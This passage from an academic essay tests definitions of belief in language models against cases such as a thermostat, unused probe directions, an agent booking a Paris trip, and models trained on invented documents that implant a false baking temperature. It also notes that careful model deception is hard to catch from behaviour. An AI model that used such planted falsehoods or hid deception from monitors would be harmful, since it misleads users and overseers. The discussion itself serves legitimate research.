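**The thermostat.** A classifier could also read the position of a thermostat's switch, so the probe definition counts the thermostat as a believer. The thermostat uses its information, so the four-condition and behavioural definitions don't exclude it completely. But it has no states for conjunctions of claims, covers only one subject and can only turn the heating on or off. Treating it as a rational agent that thinks the room is cold correctly predicts what it does, but so does describing how the switch works. The stricter definition excludes it because its state guides only one task. McCarthy and Searle disagreed about whether thermostats have beliefs, so a definition's verdict on this case is not a good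 reason to reject it.

**The unused direction.** In the imaginary two-entry model, the truth score has no effect. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a real model whose readable states had only limited influence. The model moved through a small grid, picking up a key to open a door on the way to a goal. Probes detected whether it had the key with 100% accuracy before it reasoned about its next move, and with 89.5% accuracy afterward.

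Okcu and colleagues also measured how badly the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs. They inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. If the decoded belief makes moving left worth 3 points and moving up worth 1, and the model moves up, the gap is 2. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. The comparison is rough because they estimated the values separately for the two stages, but the model's actions fitted the decoded states better after those states had become harder to read. Replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision strongly redirected its next move, while editing the readable activations gave little control over it. How easily a probe can read a state is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

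A model with an unused direction may still believe that Paris is in France because of some other state. The behavioural and stricter definitions allow for this, since they rule out only the unused direction as the basis of the belief. The grid experiment is harder for the behavioural definition, because in three examples the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. Its moves suggest that it didn't know about the wall, even though its reports suggest that it did. One failure of this kind is compatible with belief, since people who can read sometimes push doors marked "pull". But if a model kept doing it, we couldn't base good predictions on the belief.

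**The implanted fact.** The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents used the false cake temperature in practical tasks and usually defended it in argument. This case mostly satisfies all four definitions, for different reasons. The planted claim is false, but Herrmann and Levinstein only require most of the decoded states to be true. It is less certain that the case meets their condition of use, because nobody has shown that the truth score caused the model to write 450°F into the oven's code. The behavioural definition doesn't require that link. A rational agent that had read thousands of documents giving the higher temperature would probably believe them.

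The stricter definition also requires testing what makes the model revise a claim. We would expect a belief to survive a weak argument, but a model that kept the claim after a series of burnt cakes would be failing to respond to evidence. We would also check whether the model's confidence stayed the same when a mistake would ruin a wedding cake instead of a snack.

The definitions differ most on the deceived model. It fails the accuracy condition, a drawback that Herrmann and Levinstein accept. Under the behavioural definition, the model believes that Paris is in Japan. This verdict is more natural, because the model's information supports the claim and we can predict its travel plans by supposing that it has this belief. The model also meets the stricter definition, provided that it would revise the belief after seeing good maps.

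**The trip to Paris.** The agent's flight booking is better evidence of belief than a model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", because the agent had to use the tower's location for a purpose the user described without naming the city. But having a belief doesn't require the ability to book flights. A completely paralysed person can still believe that the tower is in Paris. A model without tools may have the same disposition to book the right flight, and we could find out by giving it the tools.

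One booking also has several possible explanations. The agent may have searched for "Eiffel Tower trip" and chosen the first package, or it may only associate the tower with flights to Paris, like the edited model that sent tourists to Rome. To support the behavioural verdict, we could ask the agent which language to learn before the trip, or whether someone staying in Rome could visit the tower on foot. If it answers "French" and "no", the belief that the tower is in Paris explains both answers as well as the booking.

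To test the stricter definition, a researcher could give the agent a reliable report that engineers have dismantled the tower and rebuilt it in Lyon. The agent should then book a trip to Lyon. The researcher could also compare how the agent handles a refundable ticket and one that the user can't change. The agent might reasonably check a map before buying the unchangeable ticket, but its estimate of the tower's location should stay the same until it has seen the map. A probe could help measure that estimate, but the booking doesn't show whether the agent has a truth direction.

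**The inconsistent human.** David Lewis had conflicting beliefs about a street and a railway in Princeton. Under the probe definition, we can't say what he believed without a truth probe for his brain. Yet people knew what others believed long before anyone could scan a brain, so a definition of belief shouldn't start from a probe, even if someone eventually builds one that works on people.

The other three definitions count Lewis as a believer only because they allow for imperfection. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for the theory of belief to be useful. We don't know whether the human brain stores beliefs in a uniform format, so we would have to leave the uniformity condition open. Under the behavioural definition, we can predict most of what Lewis would do in Princeton from his belief that the street runs east to west, but we should expect worse predictions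 where his beliefs conflict. He also corrected himself when he considered the beliefs together, as the stricter definition would lead us to expect.

### What the remaining definitions cost

After we reject the probe definition, each of the other three can exclude the snow and include the human, but each has a price.

Under the four conditions, the deceived model has no beliefs about where cities are, unless we replace accuracy with a standard that is harder to test. Distinguishing belief from acceptance also takes further experiments, and the definition can't be applied to a closed model because it requires access to the model's activations. But unlike the behavioural definition, the four conditions specify what to check once a researcher has found a direction.

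Under the behavioural definition, activation directions are irrelevant to whether a model has beliefs, although a direction could help explain how the model comes to behave like a believer. Some researchers will welcome this, but it will disappoint those who wanted a way to catch a model lying, since careful deception is hard to detect from behaviour alone, as Yamin and colleagues concede.

The behavioural definition also requires us to decide whose behaviour to predict. Wilder asks whether the believer is the underlying model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability each time. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had just produced. The differences between runs are ordinary disagreements if each run is a separate believer,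 but signs of incoherence if the underlying model is the believer.

The main drawback of the stricter definition is that we can seldom apply it yet. It requires interventions or carefully varied tasks, as well as separate changes to the evidence and the stakes, and few experiments include all of this. Anyone who adopted it would have to call most reported beliefs unconfirmed, including those of the models trained on false documents.

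The definition also needs a standard for responding to evidence, and experiments on models give further reasons not to require perfect Bayesian updating. Sobotka and colleagues found that models, like people, gave too much weight to the earliest and latest observations, and that their updates drifted away from Bayes's theorem in long games. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that some ways of presenting evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others led models to use a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results on the task because the models' starting probabilities were inaccurate. A believer with bad starting assumptions may do better by departing from the theorem, so the definition should require only that strong evidence move the state in the right direction.

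Some human beliefs seem to fail even this weaker requirement. A father may keep believing that his son is innocent despite overwhelming evidence of the son's guilt, and he may become more certain as the possible sentence gets longer. Under the stricter definition, his attitude seems closer to hope or loyalty than to belief. Grace Helton's view supports that conclusion if he is unable to change his mind. But he will tell the police that his son is innocent, spend his savings on an appeal and be astonished by a confession, and most people would say that he believes it. To count his attitude as a belief, we have to require only that a believer's states generally respond to evidence and ignore the stakes, allowing exceptions for particular beliefs. A model could then have a few beliefs that no evidence would shift, provided that most of its others responded normally.
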